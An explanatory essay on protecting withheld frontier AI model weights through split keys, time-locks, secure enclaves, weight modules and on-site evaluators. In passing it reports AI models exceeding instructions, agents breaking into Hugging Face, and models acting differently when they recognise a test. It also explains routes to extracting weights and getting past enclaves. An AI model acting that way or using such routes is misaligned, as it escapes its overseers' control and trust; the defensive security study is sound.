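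In the largest cryptocurrency theft on record, thieves took 401,347 units of the currency ether from a "cold wallet" belonging to the exchange Bybit on 21 February 2025 (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, 2025). The loss was about $1.5 billion, according to the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). At least three people, each with a separate signing key, had to approve any payment from the wallet, but a web page was their shared weakness. Separate signing keys differ from shares of one key but have the same purpose.

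The attackers got around those keys without stealing them. They broke into the computer of a developer at Safe{Wallet}, the service through which Bybit's signers reviewed and approved payments, and altered the code of its web page. The page behaved normally for everyone except Bybit's signers, who handed the attackers control of the wallet when they approved what looked like a routine internal transfer. The signers' own devices may have shown the real request, but in a form that Rivas and colleagues say could easily have been mistaken for the intended one.

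Holders of key shares will be asked to release them so that an approved laboratory can test an approved model. If they all read that request on one system, whoever controls the system can show them a false request and use their shares to open the model. Rivas and colleagues recommend readable requests, devices that display what the signer is approving, and an independent check against a fixed policy. For a sealed model, the request could include the digest of the encrypted package, the machine that will open it and the time by which it must be wiped. Each holder would compare these with its own records, on its own equipment, and telephone the laboratory on a number it already has.

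### Splitting the weights instead of the key

Another option is to split the model itself among the parties, instead of a key. In *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) proposed this for parties who want to control a model jointly while they train or use it. One party might hold the first layer and another the rest. The first runs the input through its layer and sends the result to the second, which finishes the calculation. No party can run the model without the others, and splitting it adds little computation. The cryptographic alternatives that Martic and colleagues considered required more than 24 or more than 1,000 times as much computation for each multiplication.

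But a thief with most of a model has a head start on retraining the rest. To measure how much, Martic and colleagues trained a model, replaced one part with fresh random numbers and trained it again. They defined the hardness of completing the model as

$$\text{hardness} = \frac{\text{training steps needed to repair the model}}{\text{training steps first needed to reach the same performance}},$$

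using the fastest repair method available. A value of 1 means that the stolen part is worthless, and 0 means that the missing part gives no protection.

For both image-recognition networks tested, AlexNet and ResNet50, recovering full performance took about 40% of the original training in many settings. Partial recovery often took much less, especially for ResNet50. Like today's large language models, ResNet50 is a *residual* network, in which each block of layers adds to the previous block's result instead of replacing it. The number of missing weights made surprisingly little difference. Models that had learned video games by reinforcement learning were harder to repair, though one became much easier to repair when the attacker also had a store of the original model's experience.

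The 40% is an upper limit on the protection, because Martic and colleagues tried only four repair methods and thought much faster ones probably existed. However, they gave their attacker all the training data, which a thief may not have. The models were tiny by current standards, so the figure is weak evidence about a frontier model. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance (2024)* still listed model splitting as an open problem with relatively little prior work.

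For storage, splitting the key is clearly better than splitting the model. If a model cost $100 million to train and was split with a hardness of 40%, a thief with the stolen part can complete the model for $40 million or less. A thief with the encrypted tapes and two shares of a 3-of-5 key still has to spend the full $100 million. Splitting the model lets the parties keep control while it runs, which a split key can't do, but running a model without exposing it is a separate problem with other proposed solutions.

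### Who should hold the shares

Developers already require more than one person to approve access to weights. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) described such a rule for the storage that held its research models, and Anthropic has a two-party rule. Access-control software enforces these rules, so an attacker or administrator who controls the software may be able to change them. A split key doesn't have that weakness, because two shares of a 3-of-5 key aren't enough to reconstruct it, however the software is configured.

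Splitting the key has little benefit if all the holders work for the developer, because one manager can put pressure on all of them and one court order can reach them all. Outside evaluators, universities, law firms, commercial vault companies and governments could each hold a share. None of them would need the security of a frontier developer, because a share on its own is useless. They would need a safe, a named successor for the person in charge of it, and a reason to still be looking after the share in ten years. The last requirement may be the hardest to meet, since looking after a share would not be anyone's main job.

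In a *k*-of-*n* scheme, any *n* − *k* + 1 holders can also prevent the model from being opened, by refusing to use their shares or by destroying them. Shamir had "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests" in mind and warned that giving everyone a veto could paralyse the group. In a 3-of-5 scheme, a party with two shares can neither open the model alone nor block the others. If each government can reach at most two shares, it can't seize enough to open the model, and the other three holders can still open it without its consent. All three of their shares would be needed, however, so losing one more would lock the model.

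Sometimes the developer and the outsiders should both have to agree to decrypt the model. The dealer can arrange this by choosing a random number *A* and a second number *B* that add up to the key, then dividing *A* among the developer's staff and *B* among the outsiders. Suppose the staff use a 2-of-3 scheme and the outsiders a 3-of-5, with the same 5% risks as before. A thief would then have to obtain enough shares from both groups, and the chance of that is about 1 in 120,000 per year. The chance of a lockout is about 0.8%, because the key is lost if either group loses its number. That seems a good trade-off for a dangerous model, provided the two groups don't share a weakness.

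### What happens once the model is open

The key holders control only whether someone can decrypt the weights. Once they consent, whoever runs the computer that decrypts the weights can make a fully usable copy, even during a one-day test, and the holders can't withdraw their consent afterwards. Splitting the key also doesn't stop a dishonest developer from keeping a second copy of the weights or the key, so someone other than the developer has to watch the weights being encrypted and the key being split.

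So the number of times the weights are decrypted may matter more than the choice of *k*. If each decryption carries a 1% chance that somebody copies the weights, the chance over ten decryptions is nearly 10%, about 80 times the yearly risk of theft from the 3-of-5 scheme. Safety researchers might want far more than ten sessions with a model.

The holders can reduce the risk of each opening by setting conditions for their consent, such as inspecting the isolated machine beforehand and having their own representatives in the room. After the test, the developer should encrypt the weights under a new key and issue new shares, since the computer that opened the old package may have kept the old key. The developer also has to destroy every tape encrypted under the old key, because that key would still decrypt them.

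## Time-locks and encryption that opens on a condition

Under commercial or political pressure, enough key holders might agree to open a sealed model early. A time-lock is meant to prevent them and the developer from opening it before a set date. *Witness encryption*, a related but much less developed idea, replaces the date with a condition, so anyone who can prove a certain statement can decrypt the weights.

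### Repeated squaring

In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996) wanted to encrypt a message so that even its sender couldn't read it before a chosen time. This requires a calculation that extra computers can't speed up. A key short enough for one computer to find in a year by trying every possibility wouldn't work, because a thousand computers could divide up the search and finish in under nine hours.

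The one they chose was repeated squaring. The puzzle's creator multiplies two secret primes, *p* and *q*, to get *n*, and picks a starting number *a*. The solver squares *a* modulo *n*, squares the result, and carries on for *t* rounds to reach

$$a^{2^t} \pmod n.$$

Each squaring starts from the result of the one before, so a second computer would have nothing to do until the first had finished. Better circuits can make each squaring faster, but nobody knows how to skip any without the two primes. (Nobody has proved that it's impossible, either.)

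The creator can skip almost all of the squarings. Powers of *a* modulo *n* repeat every (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) steps if *a* and *n* have no common factor, so the creator can divide 2^*t* by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) and use the remainder as the exponent instead.

Take *p* = 11 and *q* = 23, so that *n* = 253 and the powers repeat every 220 steps. Let *a* be 2 and *t* be one million. The solver gets 4, 16, 3 (because 256 − 253 = 3), 9, 81 and so on, with nearly a million squarings to go. The creator works out in about 25 short steps that 2^1,000,000 leaves a remainder of 56 when divided by 220, and then needs only

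$$2^{56} = 2^{8} \times 2^{16} \times 2^{32} \equiv 3 \times 9 \times 81 = 2187 \equiv 163 \pmod{253}.$$

The solver will also arrive at 163, a million squarings later. Corduan (2023), in *Time-lock puzzles*, gives the formula for hiding a key *K* behind this number:

$$C_K = K + a^{2^t} \pmod n.$$

If the key is 100, the creator publishes 263 modulo 253, which is 10, together with *n*, *a* and *t*. The solver subtracts 163 from 10 and gets −153, which is 100 modulo 253.

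For a sealed model, *K* would be the AES key to the tapes and *n* would be at least 2,048 bits long. The creator could set the puzzle with only about 3,000 multiplications, even if solving it takes trillions of squarings. The creator must then destroy the two primes and every other copy of the key. Outsiders have to trust or watch the creator do this, as with the dealer of key shares.

### The LCS35 puzzle

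In April 1999, MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science sealed a time capsule for its 35th anniversary. Rivest supplied a puzzle, LCS35, whose solution would be the signal to open it. The puzzle required about 80 trillion squarings, which he expected to take about 35 years. For this estimate, he assumed that processors would reach about 10 gigahertz by 2012 and become another five times faster by 2034. In 2017, a codebreaking columnist still expected nobody to solve the puzzle before 2033, a forecast he withdrew on ScienceBlogs (2019).

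Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, solved the puzzle in April 2019. According to MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*, he had spent three and a half years on the calculation. He used a single core of an ordinary processor, which works out at about 720,000 squarings a second. A rival team led by Simon Peffers was close to finishing a two-month run, approximately, on programmable chips configured for it. The team's speed was about 15 million squarings a second, roughly 20 times Fabrot's.

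Rivest overestimated future clock speeds, which never reached 10 gigahertz. He still made the puzzle too short, because chips came to do more work in each clock cycle and programmers found faster ways to multiply large numbers. Anyone who time-locks a model for decades has to make the same kind of forecast about computing speed.

Fabrot started more than 16 years after the puzzle appeared, and if nobody had tried, it would still be unsolved. A squaring puzzle opens after someone has done a fixed amount of work, so the date it opens depends on when they start.

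Over a pause of months, hardware doesn't improve much, and the larger problem is that some people have much faster machines than others. A lock set to last a year on Fabrot's processor would open in about 17 days on Peffers' chips, while one set to last a year on Peffers' chips would take Fabrot's processor about 21 years. The developer can narrow this gap by buying the fastest hardware on the market, but a state could build something faster in secret.

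### Release by a network at a set time

Timed release can also work without a long calculation if a group of organisations publishes the decryption key at the set time. The best-known group runs *drand*, a service that Cloudflare, the Swiss university EPFL and others started in 2019 to supply public random numbers. Its members hold shares of one private key, as in a threshold scheme. Every three seconds, enough of them jointly sign the next round number and publish the signature. In 2023, Nicolas Gailly, Kelsey Melissaris and Yolan Romailler described *tlock*, which uses these signatures as decryption keys. A developer can work out which round falls on a given date (six months is about 5.3 million rounds) and encrypt the AES key to that round.

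The method relies on a *pairing*, an operation *e* on elliptic-curve points that multiplies hidden exponents:

$$e(g^{x}, h^{y}) = e(g, h)^{xy}.$$

Let *s* be the network's private key, *g*^*s* its public key, and *H*(*r*) a point computed from the round number *r*. The developer picks a random number *u*, publishes *g*^*u*, and hides the AES key behind

$$e(g^{s}, H(r))^{u} = e(g, H(r))^{su}.$$

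At round *r* the network publishes its signature, *H*(*r*)^*s*. Anyone can then compute

$$e(g^{u}, H(r)^{s}) = e(g, H(r))^{su},$$

which is the same value, and recover the AES key. A thief who tries earlier has *g*^*u* and *g*^*s* but needs *u*, *s* or the signature.

This lock opens within seconds of the chosen time, and a faster computer can't open it sooner. The developer has to trust the network instead. Enough colluding members, or an intruder who controls enough of their machines, can sign a future round today and open everything encrypted to it without anyone else noticing. If the network shuts down before the date, nobody can ever open the model. The members joined to provide random numbers, not to guard something that cost more than $100 million to make, and a frontier model would give intelligence services a new reason to attack them.

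In 2015, Tibor Jager proposed a time-lock based on Bitcoin, a network that nobody controls. *Time-Lock Puzzles in Relation to Bitcoin* (Yu, 2018) describes Bitcoin's role in the proposal as a "computational reference clock". Bitcoin's participants already do an enormous amount of computation to add blocks to a public chain, so the lock could open when the chain reaches a certain length. Making decryption depend on the chain's length is difficult, and Jager turned to witness encryption to do it.

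### Encrypting to a statement

Sanjam Garg and three colleagues introduced witness encryption in 2013. The sender chooses a statement and encrypts a message so that anyone with evidence for the statement, called a *witness*, can decrypt it. A computer must be able to check the witness. For the statement "this sudoku has a solution", the witness is a completed grid. If the statement is false, nobody can decrypt the message. A sealed model would also need protection when the statement is true, or may become true, but its witness is hard to find. This requires a stronger guarantee that anyone able to decrypt can also produce the witness.

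Nobody can do this at a useful scale. Other cryptographers broke many of the early versions of the mathematics behind the first design. Later designs have better foundations, but their cost is still prohibitive, and it grows with the size of the program that checks the witness. For Jager's clock, the program would have to check every new block in the chain. One block takes around 60,000 elementary logic steps, and Bitcoin adds about 26,000 blocks in six months, so the program would need

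$$26{,}000 \times 60{,}000 \approx 1.6 \text{ billion}$$

steps. Known methods are impractical for programs far smaller than that.

### A pause ends on a judgement

Better witness encryption wouldn't settle when a pause should end. Gwern notes in *Time-lock encryption* that it is hard to imagine abstract mathematics observing an assassination and then releasing the victim's files. The condition for releasing a withheld model is even harder to verify, because even a person with direct access to the facts has to use judgement. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after weighing the model's persistence against its unauthorised behaviour, and no program can check whether the company weighed them correctly.

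A developer could choose a condition that a program can check, such as "the misuse filter blocks 99.9% of these 10,000 dangerous requests". The developer could then train the filter on those same requests, but real attackers would write new ones. Keeping the list secret would help, but someone would have to choose the requests and guard them, so the scheme would again depend on people, which it was meant to avoid.

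The condition is more accurately stated as approval by particular people. The pairing method already supports this if the round number is replaced with a sentence such as "the safeguards for model X are adequate". If a review board's members sign that sentence with their shared key, the signature decrypts the weights. This is a narrow kind of witness encryption that works today. Compared with giving the members shares of the AES key, it lets them use one signing key for any number of models and gives whoever opens the model a signed statement of what the board approved. But a board that is mistaken or coerced can open the model just as easily, so the developer still has to find an institution that it and the public can trust.

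A pure time-lock opens on a set date without anyone's approval, even if the danger hasn't passed. In August 2026, OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks but kept its largest run on hold for longer, and a fixed date doesn't allow that choice. A developer can encrypt its own tapes again with a later date, but any copy a thief already has will still open on the original date. The developer also can't make the lock open earlier, even if researchers urgently need to study the model to understand a failure in one of its successors.

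A time-lock is more useful for setting a minimum term. The developer can choose two random numbers that add up to the AES key, time-lock one and divide the other among key holders. Nobody can then open the model before the date, whatever the commercial pressure, and the key holders can still refuse to open it afterwards. If the time-lock fails early, the holders' number still protects the weights. If the time-lock never opens because the network it depends on has closed, the model is lost.

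The developer could also use a long time-lock as insurance against lost key shares. The holders could open the model at any time, and anyone with the tapes could open it after, say, 20 years. This only makes sense if everyone involved expects the model to be harmless by then.

### How long the locks last

A thief who copies an encrypted model can store it until someone finds a way to decrypt it. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) calls this a "harvest-now-decrypt-later" attack, and CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned in December 2026 that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. The encryption therefore has to last for as long as the stolen weights would be dangerous, which may be much longer than the pause.

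| Part of the lock | What it relies on | Against a large quantum computer |
|---|---|---|
| AES-256 on the tapes | A symmetric cipher, with the same key for locking and unlocking | Should hold |
| Shamir's key shares | No unproven assumption | Hold |
| Squaring puzzle | The difficulty of factoring *n* | Opens almost at once |
| Release by drand | Elliptic-curve pairings | Opens almost at once |
| ML-KEM, a new standard for exchanging keys | Problems about *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions | Should hold |

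AI systems now contribute to attacks on most of these. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, found with Mythos Preview. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack covers seven of the ten rounds in AES-128, while AES-256 has 14. The attack also requires an impractical number of chosen plaintexts, which are texts that the attacker gets someone to encrypt with the secret key. A thief who only has a stolen tape can't get texts encrypted this way, so the result does little to weaken the case for AES-256 on a sealed model.

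Squaring puzzles are much more vulnerable, because a quantum computer that factors *n* gives the thief the creator's shortcut. Estimates of the computing effort this would take are falling. That effort is usually measured in *logical qubits* (error-corrected units of quantum memory) and Toffoli gates (resource-intensive three-qubit operations). *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (November 2026) used a search driven by language models to redesign the circuit for factoring a 2,048-bit number. Its best designs cut the product of qubits and gates by 70.1% compared with a 2025 design by Craig Gidney. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (November 2026) reports 46% fewer gates than an earlier circuit at 1,806 logical qubits.

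These are designs for machines that don't exist yet. According to Cloudflare, the largest number a quantum computer had factored without cheating as of October 2025 was 15. But Cloudflare warned against relying on that record, because even conservative estimates leave less than three years between quantum computers beating ordinary ones at factoring and breaking real keys. A ten-year squaring puzzle could therefore become useless with very little notice.

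A developer with plenty of processors can avoid factoring. It could have 180 processor cores each start from a different random number and apply a hash function repeatedly for a day. It would then encrypt each later chain's starting number with the final result of the chain before it, and the AES key with the result of the last chain. The developer finishes in a day because the chains run in parallel, but the solver has to run them in order, which takes 180 days on the same hardware. No quantum shortcut is known. The developer has to do as much computation as the solver, but this is a small amount for a company that trains frontier models. The solver's speed is still uncertain.

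On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced in a joint statement that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not say which methods were affected. Google and Mozilla had by then begun to abandon P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. CNA could not confirm in *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* that P-256 was the one at risk, and one cryptographer saw no sign of a practical break. drand also relies on an elliptic curve, but a different one. Until the companies disclose more, outsiders can't tell whether the weaknesses extend to drand's curve or to the factoring problem behind squaring puzzles. This is reason enough not to use either kind of time-lock as a model's only protection.

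The joint statement exempted the new post-quantum standards, including ML-KEM, but Anthropic had published a separate result about these standards on 30 November. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) describes a quantum algorithm, found with unreleased Claude models, that solves some of the underlying lattice problems faster than earlier methods, but only at sizes far beyond those in use. A review group of 21 cryptographers estimated that breaking today's encryption this way would take at least a 302-digit number of quantum operations, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). The group thought it reasonable to expect improvements.

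Anthropic became somewhat less confident in the long-term security of *structured* lattices, whose extra regularity makes ML-KEM efficient, and somewhat more confident in unstructured ones. The result may matter more for witness encryption, since many schemes for computing on encrypted data depend on lattices. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, responded that such schemes "desperately need" foundations other than lattices, at least as a backup.

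Research of this kind also happens outside the developers' laboratories. *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) credits its main result, on a problem related to lattice encryption, to a conversation between its author and ChatGPT-5.6 Sol. The algorithm isn't an attack on standard lattice encryption, because it needs more quantum data than the known link between that problem and lattice encryption can supply.

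*AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by thezvi, reproduces the review group's advice to design systems so that their operators can quickly replace a weakened algorithm, and to favour hybrids that combine methods with different mathematical foundations. Hybrids are more useful for a sealed model, because replacing an algorithm protects the tapes in the vault but not a copy already stolen, whereas a thief with a copy of a hybrid has to break every layer. The simplest precaution is to deliver the key shares by hand, so that the secrecy of the AES key doesn't depend on any public-key method.

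If a thief eventually succeeds, the harm depends on why the developer withheld the model. A model withheld for its ability to find flaws in the software of 2026 will become much less useful to a thief as people patch or replace that software. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous would still be useful decades later.

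## Safety research on a model that stays locked

Researchers usually want to study a withheld model for the same reason its developer withheld it. If the model keeps exceeding its instructions, they need to find out why and check whether a fix works. If it is too good at breaking into computers, they need to measure its skill and test the filters meant to contain it. The withheld model is often the best evidence about the danger that caused the pause. But researchers can't experiment on the model while it is stored on a tape in a vault, and each time the key holders unlock it, they expose it again to the kinds of theft that cold storage had prevented.

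Several technologies are designed to let people use a model without being able to copy it. How much they help depends on what researchers need to do.

### Four levels of access

| Access | What researchers can do with it | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Test abilities, refusals and behaviour in staged situations | Outputs, which a thief can use to train an imitation |
| Activations | Look for signs of deception that the outputs don't show | The model's design and, in full recordings, its weights |
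| Fine-tuning | Remove refusals to measure full ability; try out a fix | A new version of the model, perhaps more dangerous than the first |
| Full weights | Run any experiment, including ones nobody planned for | Everything |

Queries expose the least, but they still leak some information about the model. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20, using the probabilities that the public interface returned along with the text. A thief who sees only the text can train another model to imitate the original, which is called *distillation*.

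Queries can also give researchers misleading results. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI showing that a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. In May, Apollo Research (2026) warned that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon find it hard to make rigorous claims about loss of control. Apollo is one of those evaluators and would benefit from the access, but tests that a model can recognise are still a problem.

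A model calculates intermediate numbers, called activations, for each token on the way to its answer. Researchers can train a *probe*, a small classifier that takes these activations as input, to detect whether the model recognises a test even when its answer doesn't show this.

Full recordings of activations are much more sensitive than they look, because anyone who has the numbers going into and out of a layer can solve for its weights. Suppose a tiny layer has four secret weights and turns (*x*, *y*) into (*ax* + *by*, *cx* + *dy*). If it turns (1, 1) into (3, 3) and (1, 2) into (4, 6), then *a* + *b* = 3 and *a* + 2*b* = 4, so *a* is 2 and *b* is 1. The other two weights are 0 and 3. A layer with 16,384 inputs takes 16,384 sufficiently different tokens, or about 12,000 words of text, and one recording can cover every layer at once. (A model that uses only some of its weights for each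 token takes more text, and rounding makes the answer approximate.)

It's safer to analyse the activations where the model is kept and take away only the results, such as a probe, which fits in 33 kilobytes for a layer of that width. The raw activations of a 100-layer model take up about 3.3 megabytes per token, so a recording of 300,000 tokens is as large as a one-terabyte set of weights. A guard checking outgoing files that large can't tell from their size whether they contain activations or weights.

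Researchers need to fine-tune the model because its refusals of dangerous requests may hide what it can do. Gekker and colleagues note that relatively few training examples can remove a model's safeguards while leaving its abilities intact. Researchers who do this must then destroy the altered version or seal it too.

### Secure enclaves

A *secure enclave*, also called a trusted execution environment, is an isolated part of a processor that runs code and holds data which the machine's operator can't read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how to run a model inside one. For a sealed model, the procedure would go roughly like this:

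1. The developer encrypts the weights and publishes the source code of a loader, the program that will decrypt and run them. Everyone with a stake in the model checks that the loader can't leak the weights. They each compile it and compare the results, in case whoever built the official version added something.
2. The researchers start the loader on a machine with an enclave. The hardware hashes the software as it starts, including the operating system, and blocks other programs from the enclave's memory.
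3. The loader creates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs a document containing the hashes and the public key. This step is called *remote attestation*, because it lets someone elsewhere check what the machine is running.
4. A key service verifies the signature and compares the hashes with those of the approved software. If they match, it encrypts the key to the weights with the loader's public key, so that only this enclave can read it.
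5. The enclave decrypts the weights and runs the model. AI calculations happen on separate chips, and some of these, including Nvidia's H100, have enclaves of their own. The weights can therefore travel to the chip in encrypted form, and the chip decrypts them in its private memory.

For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when somebody needs to decrypt the weights. The holders of a split key could also replace the key service. Each would check the attestation document and send its share encrypted for that enclave, so the shares would combine only inside the chip. This would remove the main weakness of an ordinary opening, which is that whoever runs the computer can keep a usable copy.

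Enclaves suit queries much better than other kinds of research. Pattern Labs and Anthropic limit their design to running a model and leave out fine-tuning and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings). An enclave turns off the debugging tools that could record activations from outside, so any experiment that records them has to be part of the approved loader. A loader for queries may rarely need to change, but researchers often rewrite their code several times a day, and each change produces a new hash that somebody has to review. One compromise is to approve a fixed set of analysis tools, with a limit on how much data each can send out. Researchers could do a great deal with those tools, but they couldn't invent a new method on the spot.

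The design also treats the AI chip as a single device and doesn't cover the links between chips. A one-terabyte model is too large for a single chip, so those links would carry the model's activations and perhaps its weights.

### Weaknesses of enclaves

The enclave's security depends on many parts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the risks into flaws in the purchased technology and mistakes by the people who use it. The first group includes hardware that leaks secrets through timing or power use, physical attacks on memory, bugs in the chip's own software, and components tampered with before delivery. If an attacker steals the key that signs attestation documents, any computer can pose as a genuine enclave. In October 2025, university researchers announced that they had extracted such keys from fully updated Intel machines in the laboratory. Their attack, TEE.fail, used less than $1,000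 of equipment attached to a server's memory.

Mistakes by users can be just as serious. The operator may leave a debugging mode on, or forget to withdraw approval from an old loader with a known flaw. An attacker can then start the old loader and exploit the flaw. If the key service runs on a commercial cloud, a thief who takes over the developer's administrator account may be able to edit the rules and approve their own request.

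RAND's two highest security levels avoid that last problem by requiring the enclave to generate the key and never release it. This works for a model in constant use, but it is a bad rule for one that may stay sealed for years, because some enclaves have no permanent storage and lose their keys when the machine shuts down.

Enclaves make theft harder for criminals and most insiders, but Gekker and colleagues say existing ones were not built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries. The developer would therefore be unwise to rely on an enclave in an ordinary data centre to stop a state. It would be more sensible to use one inside the guarded, disconnected room where the developer would otherwise decrypt the weights on a normal machine, so that an attacker would have to get past both the room's security and the enclave.

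### The secure weight module

A *secure weight module* is a proposed device that stores the weights and runs the model entirely inside a tamper-resistant case. Gekker and colleagues describe a chip with no operating system and no general-purpose instructions, only circuits for the operations needed to run a model. One part of its memory would hold the weights, and the developer could write to it only once. A separate part would hold prompts, intermediate values and answers, and the wiring between the two would provide no path out for the weights. An independent monitor would watch for invalid operations. If someone opened the case, the module would erase its contents.

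A simple, single-purpose chip is appealing because it has much less to attack than an enclave, which relies on dozens of components. A failure in any of those components can expose the weights. Engineers might be able to prove mathematically that the simpler chip is secure.

The module would still have to send out answers, so its designers need to limit how much information those answers can carry. Suppose a saboteur has found a way to hide the weights in them. If the model chooses among about 131,000 possible tokens, each token can carry at most 17 bits. A terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so at 1,000 tokens a second, getting it all out would take

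$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12}}{17 \times 1{,}000} \approx 4.7 \times 10^{8} \text{ seconds},$$

or 15 years. Now suppose the module also reports a 16-bit probability for every possible token. Each step could then carry about 2.1 million bits, and the same theft would take little more than an hour.

To protect the weights, Gekker and colleagues propose returning only the most likely tokens, adding noise and watching for suspicious patterns of queries. They also suggest hiding the model's *chain of thought*, the text it writes while working towards an answer. These restrictions would remove much of what safety researchers want to see, and the write-once memory would rule out ordinary fine-tuning. A module for research would need a wider interface than one for customers, which would make its weights easier to steal.

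Limits on the interface protect less well against distillation, because a model trained on another's outputs can acquire much of its ability without reproducing its weights. Gekker and colleagues consider this an open problem. Distillation is easier to manage for a sealed model, since a few dozen researchers generate far fewer outputs than millions of customers.

Nobody can buy a secure weight module. The closest existing devices guard cryptographic keys and contain fairly simple chips, whereas this module would need something like a full AI processor. Gekker and colleagues cite leading firms' estimates that tamper resistance strong enough to hold against a state would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and they think the finished module is probably several years away. They suggest the module should slow the model by less than 10%. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled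 Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, also list tamper resistance as an open challenge, though they think such hardware could let outside auditors run sophisticated evaluations without direct access to the weights.

In a workshop survey by Gekker and colleagues, experts ranked enclaves and related methods fourth in importance among security priorities and the module eighth. Neither made the top ten for cost-effectiveness, a measure that accounts for each project's difficulty and the work already under way. Fourteen people attended the workshop, so small differences in rank mean little. The sources also overlap, since Irregular, which helped design the survey, was formerly Pattern Labs.

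A developer that used a module would still want a copy of the weights on encrypted tapes in a vault, because a false alarm could make the module erase its weights. Without another copy, the developer would have accidentally deleted the model.

### Computing on encrypted or shared weights

In principle, cryptography could remove the need for trusted hardware. *Homomorphic encryption* lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted result. A laboratory could run a sealed model this way without decrypting it, and the key holders would decrypt only the answer. Threshold decryption would let them do so without assembling the key on one machine.

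*Secure multiparty computation* splits the numbers between parties instead. Suppose a weight of 7 is split into 12 and −5, and each of two parties holds one number. To multiply the weight by an input of 3, one party calculates 36 and the other −15, which add up to 21. Neither party has learned the weight, but if they reveal the 21, anyone who knows the input can divide by 3 to get it. The parties therefore have to keep intermediate values split through every layer, including during steps that aren't simple multiplication and addition. Those steps require them to exchange many messages.

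Running a model without unlocking it is very slow. PUMA, a 2023 system that splits the calculation among three parties, needed about five minutes to produce one token with a 7-billion-weight model. An ordinary graphics chip runs a model of that size at around 40 tokens a second, so PUMA was roughly 12,000 times slower, though it ran on different hardware. At that speed, a 1,000-token answer would take about three and a half days. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that homomorphic encryption was not yet usable at the scale and speed that AI requires. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a measured slowdown for a frontier-sized model.

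Weaker protection adds less overhead. In *Secure Multiparty Generative AI*, Shrestha, Ravichandran and Kim (2024) kept the first and last layers of Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on the owner's machine and sent the rest to other servers over the internet. Three servers repeated each part of the calculation so that the owner could detect cheating.

| Arrangement | Time for 100 tokens | Slowdown |
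|---|---|---|
| Whole model on one machine | 3.3 seconds | none |
| Middle layers together on one outside server | 29 seconds | 9 times |
| Middle layers divided between two outside servers | 122 seconds | 37 times |

At 150 tokens, the last arrangement was 43 times slower. A research team could tolerate that for a few important experiments. But Shrestha and colleagues don't encrypt the weights, so their method is closer to splitting a model between parties than to sealing it. Each server has a readable copy of its own layers, and the protection fails if all the servers work together.

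### Hardened environments and embedded evaluators

In 2026, developers mostly protected research on their most dangerous models by restricting where it took place and who could do it. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. Work with Astra faced the strictest rules, including stronger isolation from the internet, so that a single compromised program could not get out by itself.

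On 18 August, many Astra projects were still waiting to move to the new environments, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first. This held up safety research far less than sealing the model would have, because the weights stayed on computers able to run them. The weakness is that OpenAI alone decided what counted as safety work, and some of the safety tests also helped prepare Astra for release.

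In the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI began bringing in outside evaluators to work at the companies instead of testing the models remotely. The table draws on NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and the evaluators' own announcements.

| Developer | Evaluator | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR (six people) | Level of risk, incidents and safety practices |
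| Anthropic | SecureBio | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether models try to subvert the means of aligning or controlling them |
| OpenAI | METR | Alignment and monitoring, mainly in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| OpenAI | Transluce (six weeks) | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
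| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analysis of models during training |

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has the widest access. According to NDTV, its team at Anthropic uses company hardware and can see roughly what the company's own risk assessors see. The team can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may object publicly to a redaction without revealing what it covers. SecureBio has narrower access and needs approval to publish.

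Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because it fears leaks by evaluators who may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it. Withholding the architecture is hard to reconcile with giving full access to activations, since recorded activations would show how many layers the model has and how wide they are.

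The evaluators also take precautions. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, and according to Clubic, even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team is doing. These measures limit leaks of information. Working on the developer's premises and equipment does more to protect the weights, because no second organisation has to store the model.

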